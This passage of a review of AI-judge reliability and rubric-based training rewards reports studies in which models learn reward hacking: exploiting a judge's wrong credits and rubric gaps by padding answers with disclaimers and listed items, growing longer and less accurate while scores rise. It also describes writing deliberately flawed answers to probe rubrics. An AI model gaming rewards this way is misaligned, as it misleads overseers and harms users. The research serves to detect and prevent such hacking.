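If a judge has an 80% chance of grading a criterion correctly, the majority of three independent votes has about a 90% chance of being correct. If the judge has only a 30% chance, the chance for the majority falls to 22%. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but makes the judge more likely to be wrong on criteria it usually gets wrong. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes. On coding tasks, GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and its balanced accuracy was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

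On Trojan-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro's 16 runs agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, and taking the majority verdict left its kappa at 0.45. The researchers used a setting that makes runs nearly alike, so more varied runs might have helped a little.

Ospanov and colleagues got a larger improvement by having the judge write a defence of every score from 0 to 7 and then rate how well the proof supported each defence. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose to 0.63, and its average over-scoring fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. Some of this gain may come from a rule that settles ties in favour of the lower score, which helps on a set where most judges score too high. The researchers also tuned the procedure on the same 48 solutions.

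### Judges that agree because they share a key

Another remedy is a panel of different judges, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. Trojan-Bench found that a shared key can make such a panel look better than it is. With the key, the average correlation between two judges' scores rose from 0.44 to 0.64, while the average correlation between a judge and the experts rose only from 0.39 to 0.50. The experts had the same key, so sharing it can't by itself explain why the judges moved closer to one another than to the experts. The judges also seem to have misapplied the key in similar ways.

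These figures limit what a panel can achieve. Suppose each judge's scores correlate v with the experts' and ρ with each other judge's. After putting the judges on a common scale, the average of k judges correlates with the experts by

v / √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

| Judges averaged | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 14 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The key adds 0.11 for a single judge but only about 0.05 for the panel of 14, because the judges' errors are more alike when they have the key. Even with the key, an average of all 14 would do worse than GPT-5 alone, which reached 0.68.

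The pattern reversed on a second set of solutions, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written to fit target scores under the marking scheme. The researchers treated these targets as correct. The key raised the judges' correlation with the targets by 0.21 and with one another by only 0.09, probably because the targets came from the scheme itself, so following it literally gave the right answer. A developer who tests a panel on labels made this way would miss the problem that appeared with the experts' scores.

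Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges of very different designs share errors. Language models kept repeating the most confident errors of the classifier Jev when the researchers gave the models more time to reason or used more expensive versions. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors of a second classifier, from another company, compared with about 48% if the errors had been independent.

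A clear example of a habit shared by AI judges comes from scoring essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while none of the five judges in the comparison with Jev put more than 4.2% there. The second classifier came much closer to the human scores, so judges don't always share such habits.

Rao and Callison-Burch combined the judges by taking the median verdict of each panel, but it was not significantly more accurate than the panel's best member in any condition. This may again be partly because the judges all read the researchers' wording of each criterion, while the human raters had worked from the original instructions.

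Peng and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research and 21% on coding. But some overlap would occur by chance. If two judges each get 10% of items wrong independently, both are wrong on 1% and at least one is wrong on 19%, an overlap of about 5%. If Peng and colleagues calculated overlap this way, their judges shared errors several times as often as chance would predict. A second judge would still catch many of the first one's mistakes, and would probably help most with precise yes-or-no criteria like those in their study.

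### What to measure before trusting a judge or a panel

For a single judge, the developer needs to know how often it wrongly gives credit and how often it wrongly denies it, for each important kind of criterion, on work as long and difficult as the real task. The developer should report these rates alongside how often the experts agree on the same items. If the judge awards partial credit, the developer also needs the average size of its errors in each direction, because a judge can rank work fairly well while scoring everything two points too high.

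A developer can also quickly find cases like the cupcake proof by running the judge with and without the key and reading the answers whose scores rise most when the key is added. If an expert finds that the scores given without the key were usually right, the developer needs a stronger judge or a scheme that specifies how its lines depend on one another.

A panel of judges should be tested for how many errors its members share on items that experts have labelled. Suppose two judges each get 30 of 300 items wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about three, and the second judge would catch 27 of the first one's mistakes. If they share 18, the second judge catches only 12, and nobody will think to check the 18 wrong verdicts on which they agree. Experts should review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones. The panel should also be more accurate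 than its best member on new items. Otherwise, the extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

These measurements hold only for the kind of answers in the sample. The developer should repeat them after changing the judge, the key or the model under test, and during training, when a model may learn to produce answers that the judge grades incorrectly.

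## Using a rubric as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a training program makes a model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Developers use rubrics to produce these scores for medical advice, scientific explanations and other work that a program can't check directly.

### From a score to a change in the model

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, describes a cheap way to get the rubrics. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Training then repeats these steps:

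1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16.
2. The AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer.
3. A program combines the verdicts into one reward per answer, usually with a weighted formula like those used for benchmarks.
4. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind most of the results below, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
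5. The program adjusts the model slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about summer, and the marking scheme gives 3 points for the tilt, 2 for the steeper sunlight and 1 for the longer days.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All three points, nothing false | 1.00 | +0.82 |
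| All three points, and the whole world has summer in June | 1.00 | +0.82 |
| Tilt and steeper sunlight, nothing false | 0.83 | 0 |
| Tilt only, nothing false | 0.50 | −1.63 |

The update encourages the second answer as much as the first, and it gives no encouragement to the third, which is entirely true.

### Why training favours what the rubric leaves out

Nothing in this process has to look for gaps in the rubric. Answers vary by chance, and the program reinforces whichever variations score well. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points and a 20% chance of being false. If a 5-point penalty covers only one in twenty of the possible false statements, the sentence changes the expected score by

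0.10 × 3 − 0.20 × 0.05 × 5 = +0.25 points.

The sentence is twice as likely to be false as to earn credit, but adding it still pays.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. If a correct decision about urgent care and a reminder to drink water have equal weights, a model can earn the same reward more easily with the reminder. The researchers checked this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the effects of the unnecessary test and the deleted advice were no larger than noise.

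Other gaps are specific to one rubric. In a medical coding example from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an answer met all four criteria even though it listed an external cause as the principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. The rubric required only that the code appear somewhere. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on questions that the evidence can't settle. In one example, an answer that asserted a probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one.

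### When the judge gives credit wrongly

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the problem of a judge misapplying the rubric from that of a rubric leaving things out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel and were not used in the training. On the model's answers from before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of the criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

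Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

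The share could rise just because the model runs out of real improvements to make, leaving mostly mistakes among the new credits, but the answers also stopped getting better. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the same model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its table gives a fifth.) The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of it.

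Larger models had the same problem. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share of wrong credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires both the steeper sunlight and the longer days, and the judge accepts an answer that mentions only one of them.
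- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer mentions the tilt, and the judge assumes that it also explained the steeper sunlight.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires that the northern half leans towards the Sun in June, and the judge accepts a general remark about the Earth's orbit.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The most common error, at 33%, was giving credit when only one of two required elements was present. Criteria that each test one thing would remove many of these cases but would not help with unstated content or loose matching.

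### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still reward the false sentence about summer. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this second problem by having the panel compare the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

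The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The table gives the average ratings on these prompts and on HealthBench, which was not part of the training.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
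| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, with 90.2% of their total weight on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

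The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more false claims but not a higher proportion of them, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from the larger number of claims.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, and the original model on 57% when it judged without it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's rubrics show smaller effects because they are better balanced, with 76.1% of their weight on inclusion. The kind of question probably matters more, because the rubrics' balance can't explain the smaller drop in the ratings. The panel gave those ratings without a rubric, and the model had trained on the other rubrics.

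### How far to trust these results

These experiments use a panel of other AI models as the standard, and the panel's instructions for judging without a rubric somewhat favoured the original model. They required the panel to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but people who want thorough answers might not have preferred the original as often as the panel did.

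Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 75 to 76. The weak judge is only slightly worse by this measure, so the panel's verdicts may overstate how often the weak judge is wrong. But the experts had labelled answers by older GPT-4 models, not answers that training had pushed towards the judge's mistakes.

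All the trained models were small by current standards, and each setting had only one training run. The evidence about the cause is also correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues observed that inclusion criteria dominated and that the answers got longer, but they didn't change the balance of criteria to test whether it caused the growth.

### Testing the cause

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical prompts with several versions of the reward. Without using a rubric, GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models with the original.

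| Reward | Preferred to the original model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Higher weights on criteria about what to avoid | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, for accuracy and necessity | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New criteria drawn from comparing outputs during training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Precision counted alongside coverage | 68.0% | 3,533 |

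Raising the penalties' weight made little difference, probably because a heavier penalty still applies only to the errors it names. The last version instead checks everything the answer contains. A judge splits the answer into sentences and asks whether each is factually correct and contributes enough to the rubric. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and the reward is

2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

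The answer about summer covers the whole marking scheme, so its coverage is 1. Its precision is 2/3 because the last of its three sentences, about the Southern Hemisphere, is false. This error lowers the reward from 1.0 to 0.8, although no criterion mentions that topic.

This reward catches false statements that the rubric's author did not foresee, but it also discourages unforeseen good points. The win rates don't show this drawback. Suppose the response's last sentence had correctly stated that the southern half has its summer in December. It still wouldn't contribute to any listed criterion, so the judge would count it as unnecessary and the reward would again be 0.8.

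GPT-5.4's instructions stressed accuracy and concision, which the new reward trains directly, and this might also have inflated the 68%. But the figure was higher, at 84.8%, with differently worded instructions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested another cause, adding up the criteria. Its researchers kept the wording of every medical criterion and changed only how the verdicts became a reward. They then measured whether the answers gave appropriate advice, using physicians' criteria left out of training. The untrained model scored 54.1, and training with the usual sum lowered this to 26.0. Grouping related criteria, and awarding points only when an answer met every criterion in a group, gave 34.9. Having the judge score the whole list at once gave 36.7. Reweighting the criteria (25.3) and making the answers 42% shorter (27.1) hardly helped.

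The sum therefore accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the damage, and none of these rewards returned the model to its starting score. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection, with no rubric reward, raised the score to 66.3. The damage also depends on the task. Under the usual sum, a comparable score fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing.

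### Three ways to change the rubric

Three other papers propose ways to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) keeps revising it while the model learns.

| Method | Main measure | Result | Comparison |
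|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Stronger judge's score late in training, 8-billion-parameter model | 30.1 in medicine, 57.4 in science | 28.2 and 50.4 with the full rubric |
| RubricArmor | Pairs of answers ranked correctly | 77.1% | 74.0% for the best rival method |
| MetaRubric | Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, three models | 72.0–78.4% | 51.6–72.4% with ordinary GRPO, 70.8–76.6% with the best other algorithm |

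The results cannot be compared because each paper used a different measure. None of these measures directly shows whether a trained model makes fewer errors that its rubric does not list.

**Dropping criteria at random.** Rubric Dropout ignores about 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step and scores all the answers to a prompt on the rest. Suppose one answer beats its group by 3 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of three criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 1.5 points, but the first is always 3 or 0, while the second is usually 1 or 2. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than a broadly better answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

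Dropout can't penalize a flaw that no criterion covers, because removing criteria adds no new checks. Its main effect was to partly reduce over-crediting by the training judge. In medicine, the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected 37.2% of all criteria with dropout, compared with 40.4% without it.

The medical gains are also uncertain. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The researchers ran only one dropout setting twice, with a 4-billion-parameter model, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout scored 23.2. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

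**Revising the rubric to catch bad answers.** RubricArmor starts with a rubric written by a language model. The model then deliberately writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. If a judge confirms the defect, the model revises the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

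It mattered that the attacker wrote actual bad answers. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, not much above the 70.1% of the unrepaired rubrics. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, growing in one test from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the gain came from better criteria.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models with the repaired rubrics and got the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every one that adjusts for length or style. They call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which is fair because they did not repeat the test of judging the same model with and without its rubric. In their main experiments, one language model wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and made the repairs, so a flaw that this model can't recognize would stay in the rubric. A repair that checks which continent Paris is in also would not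 catch a different false statement.

**Adapting the rubric to the model's errors.** Fan and Yoon start with the problem of judges giving credit for content an answer doesn't contain. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge accepted a remark that guidelines differ between regions.

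In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion, and only the lowest counts: whether the answer meets the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. A separate score for how well evidence supports the answer's claims overall limits the total reward, which helps penalize false statements that no criterion mentions. Between stages of training, a program raises the weights of the kinds of criteria the model fails most often. A language model also rewrites unclear criteria, and the method keeps a rewrite only if it brings the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel without changing the requirement.

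The method's gains are large over ordinary GRPO but only 0.2 to 1.8 points over the best other training algorithm, and each setting was run only once. A new model trained with the final rubric scored 9.04 on the hard part of HealthBench, below both the 10.56 from ordinary training with the initial rubric and the 13.02 from the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that requirements emphasized late in training suit a model that has already learned the rest. A developer who wants to reuse an adapted rubric should test it on a new model first.

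### Deciding when to stop

Stopping training earlier may help more than any of these changes to the rubric. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' science runs, the largest model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. The peak is the best of many noisy measurements, so the real advantage is somewhat smaller. To find the peak, the developer has to score saved versions of the model with a better judge than the one used in training. That judge cost at least 20 times as much per word in this study, but it only had to grade occasional samples.

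Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without using a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This difference shrank as the model learned to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. The measure, which rises as the difference shrinks, closely followed the panel's score in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's score kept rising, so the developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

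In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) make such warnings easier to test by planting known biases in a judge, so that they can identify when a model starts to exploit those biases. They have also tried using an AI agent to look for that moment in the training logs.

The stronger judge's scores and the measure that needs no judge both depend on a rubric, so they can show that the training judge is wrong but not that the rubric is incomplete. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, both the panel's score and the judge-free measure improved almost to the end, yet the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric. A developer should therefore also have people or a strong judge compare the new answers with the original model's without seeing the rubric. These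 comparisons should begin early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that its retrained medical models' score for appropriate advice fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

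## Do evaluators with a key miss flaws it does not name?

A key can leave out a serious flaw without making the evaluator any worse. Someone who has never thought about southern winters will pass the false last sentence about summer with or without the three-point marking scheme. The scheme does harm only if it leads an evaluator to miss or ignore a mistake they would otherwise have caught. To measure that harm, an experiment has to compare evaluators with and without the key on flaws it doesn't list. The closest experiments come mostly from software inspection and radiology, where the aid is a checklist, a colleague's comment or a computer's marks on an image.

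### Three ways a key could hide a flaw

An evaluator scanning the answer for the tilt, the sunlight and the length of the days may miss the flaw because they read the last sentence without taking in what it claims. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while concentrating on something else.

The evaluator may also stop too early. Once they have ticked the third point, the job seems finished, so they skim or skip the last sentence. Radiologists have a similar problem when they find one lesion in an image, stop searching and miss another.

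Or the evaluator may notice the mistake but still award three out of three, because the scheme has nowhere to count it.

These explanations predict different patterns of misses.

| | When the evaluator misses the flaw | If someone asks afterwards | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Wherever it is in the work | The evaluator can't name it | A warning about that kind of problem |
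| Stopping early | Mostly when it comes after the last listed item | The evaluator can't name it | An instruction to check everything |
| Nowhere to count it | Never, but the score ignores it | The evaluator can name it | A line on the form for other errors |

Developers might reduce early stopping by hiring more careful evaluators, but this may not help the evaluators notice flaws they don't expect. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that people who do well on vigilance tests are less likely to miss a second target after finding a first. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that cognitive ability hardly predicts who will miss something unexpected.

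An evaluator can notice a flaw and still leave it out of the score because the key has nowhere to count it. This could explain why the AI panel in the training experiments preferred one model with the rubric and the other without it, though those results don't show whether the panel saw the errors while using the rubric. Merits can go uncounted in the same way, as when experienced physicians scored low on checklists. In the software experiments that follow, reviewers could report any fault they found, so these experiments test only the other two explanations.

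### Reviewers who looked for one class of fault

Some of the best evidence against narrowing comes from inspections of software requirements, the documents that say what a program must do. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) divided 48 graduate students into 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two documents, one for a steam plant's water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of them planted. Working alone, reviewers spent up to two hours reading each document and listing faults, and then the team met to combine its lists.

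All the reviewers had a general classification of faults, and some had nothing else. Others also had a checklist of questions taken from industrial practice, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

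Reviewers with a scenario found more of the faults it targeted than reviewers with a checklist or the classification alone, and they were no less effective at finding other faults. Reviewers with the checklist did no better than those with the classification alone.

A scenario directs attention to one class of fault, so if it greatly narrowed what reviewers noticed, the test had a good chance of showing it. The documents also contained many faults outside each scenario, so the result depends less on chance than it would with a single planted bug. But the result may not carry over to marking schemes, because a scenario makes the reviewer work through the document's data and functions one at a time, and a person reading that closely may come across other faults. An evaluator can tick off three points in a short answer without reading it nearly so closely.

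Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers, in a paper also called *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Averaged over both documents, teams with scenarios found 38% of the known faults, teams with only the classification found about 26%, and teams with the checklist found about 16%. The professionals did significantly better without the checklist than with it, but each average comes from only four inspections. The checklist covered most of the faults, so its poor result isn't evidence that reviewers missed unlisted ones. It may have used up their time. Porter and Votta didn't separately analyse the faults outside each scenario, so their results support the advantage of scenarios but not the claim that reviewers using them find other faults just as well.

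### A comment about one bug

Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, came closer to testing a key. They asked 85 developers to review one of two short pieces of Java code, each containing two bugs of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers then checked who found the other matching bug and who found the bug of a different type.

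| Code | Remaining bug | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | Same type as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First piece | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second piece | Same type as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second piece | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

In the first piece, the comment was about a missing value passed into a function, which reviewers don't usually check for. The comment made them much more likely to find the second bug of that type. In the second piece, the comment was about a mistake in the program's logic, which reviewers look for anyway, and it had no clear effect.

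Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as helpful reminders and don't stop reviewers from finding other bugs. The evidence for the reminder effect is good, but the claim about other bugs is much less certain. In both pieces of code, developers who saw a comment found the different bug less often than those who didn't. Overall, 63% of those who saw a comment found it, compared with 71% of those who saw none. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 11, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no narrowing of attention to a great deal of it.

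The researchers argue that a larger experiment would probably find only a trivial effect, because seeing the comment was so weakly correlated with finding the bug. In the first piece of code, the correlation was about −0.18, which corresponds to a fall from 82% to 67% in the share of reviewers who found the bug, or roughly one extra miss for every six reviewers. If a real key reduced detection of dangerous medical advice by that much, few developers would call the effect trivial.

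Some developers who missed the different bug in the second piece said they had concentrated on the program's logic. Most reviewers look for logic bugs without a prompt, so developers in both groups had a reason to do this, even though it sounds like narrowing.

### A checklist that already covered the flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment, with 150 participants. The code they reviewed had two security flaws. It could write a user's password and email address to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four groups.

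| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own counts, 28 of 41, give 68%.)

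Asking reviewers to pay attention to security raised the share of flaws they found from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase, which is correct for the odds of finding a flaw.

The checklists had no significant effect beyond that of the instruction, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate one. The difference between the two checklist groups combined and the group that had only the instruction was close to zero for the password and about two points for MD5, each with a margin of error of almost 20 points. Some reviewers also said they had read the checklist only after finishing the review, or had ignored it.

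Both checklists included items that covered both flaws, so this experiment tests whether a list helps reviewers find what it names, not whether they miss what it leaves out. It also can't show whether thinking about security distracted reviewers from ordinary bugs, because the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code. It does suggest that a one-sentence instruction can provide most of the benefit of a detailed list, at least for reviewers who already know about the flaws. Reviewers with a checklist most often said they missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge. A checklist item about the encryption method doesn't help reviewers who think MD5 is safe, but a reference answer might.

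### Evidence that attention can narrow

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known evidence on the other side, an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013). They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in five CT scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 didn't report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of these had looked directly at it. Those 12 hadn't stopped searching before they reached the gorilla, so their misses fit a failure to notice much better than a search that ended early.

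The result shows that experts can overlook something large while searching for something else, but it provides little evidence about how often a key would cause this. The miss rate comes from radiologists with one narrow task, and measuring the effect of the instructions would require comparing them with radiologists who had a broader one. The gorilla was also especially easy to overlook because it was dark, while nodules are bright. Hults and colleagues explain that people notice unexpected objects more often when those objects resemble what they are looking for. Evaluators may therefore notice a wrong dose that the key doesn't mention more easily if the key lists other wrong doses than if it lists only points about tone.

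Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from missing things they aren't looking for. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They see this as a sign of skill, since experts learn to ignore what doesn't matter to the comparison. When the unexpected object does matter, experience can help. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. An unlisted flaw in a model's answer is more like the gun, because an evaluator who saw it would want to report it.

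Medical examples of this kind are common but hard to interpret. In one, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists checking for melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. Nobody knows how many would have missed them if they hadn't been told to look for melanoma. Hults and colleagues found 14 papers that claimed to study inattentional blindness in medicine, and concluded that most don't clearly separate it from other reasons for a miss.

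One of their examples does have a comparison, although it concerns the benefit of a key. Radiologists reading brain scans routinely missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60. As in the security experiment, people who were told to look for a particular problem found far more of it.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) came closest to measuring the harm, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty readers judged breast X-rays from 60 women, half of whom had cancer, using software that marks suspicious areas. Nineteen others judged the same X-rays without it. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software failed to mark correctly. Readers with the software detected fewer cancers overall,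 and the difference was largest for the cancers it had failed to mark.

One would expect this pattern if readers treated the marks as a complete list. But the researchers compared two separate studies with different readers, so differences between the readers may account for part of the gap. They also added the second study to explain a surprising result in the first. The software also failed far more often on this set than it would in a clinic.

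Code reviewers may rely on an AI's suggestions similarly. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 experts reviewed programs either on their own or starting from an AI-written review. Those who had the AI's review tended to concentrate on the places it pointed to instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than the unaided reviewers but did not find more of the serious ones. This is good evidence that the AI's review changed where people looked, but not that it made them miss serious problems they would otherwise have found.

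An aid may narrow evaluators' search more when it appears complete, which would reconcile these results with the small effect of a comment in the code experiment. Software that has scanned the whole image suggests that everything was checked, as does a marking scheme whose points add up to the full score, but a colleague's remark about one bug does not. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differ in the task, the people and the difficulty of the flaws. It would be easy to test by giving two groups the same list and telling only one of them that it is incomplete.

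### AI judges with rubrics and references

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges for a similar problem, along with four other biases. It calls a judge's tendency to overlook qualities that its rubric doesn't specify "criteria loophole bias".

The first test used 1,056 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from 12 kinds of task. A language model rewrote the worse answer to look good beside the rubric or reference, for example by adding trivial facts and linking words, but was told to keep its real faults. Six AI judges scored the answers with and without the rubric or reference. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's accuracy rose or fell when it had one.

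| AI judge | Rubric, original answers | Rubric, rewritten answers | Reference, original answers | Reference, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.25 | −0.59 | +2.67 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.54 | −0.88 | +4.74 | −1.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.28 | −0.11 | +3.12 | −0.19 |
| QwQ-32B | +1.68 | −2.16 | +4.00 | −1.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.40 | −2.21 | +0.57 | −4.50 |
| o4-mini | +0.57 | −0.14 | +2.75 | −1.00 |

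The documents usually helped the judges with ordinary answers but hurt them with rewritten ones in all 12 cases. Most of the losses are small enough that any one of them could be chance, though a loss in every case is notable. The paper's description of the judges as "heavily influenced" is too strong for a typical loss of about one point.

The losses also don't show that judges overlooked unlisted flaws. The paper's sample rubric gives factual accuracy 45% of the weight, so a factual error that survived the rewriting would still fall under a listed criterion. The judges more likely misapplied the rubric by giving too much credit for superficial signs of meeting its criteria.

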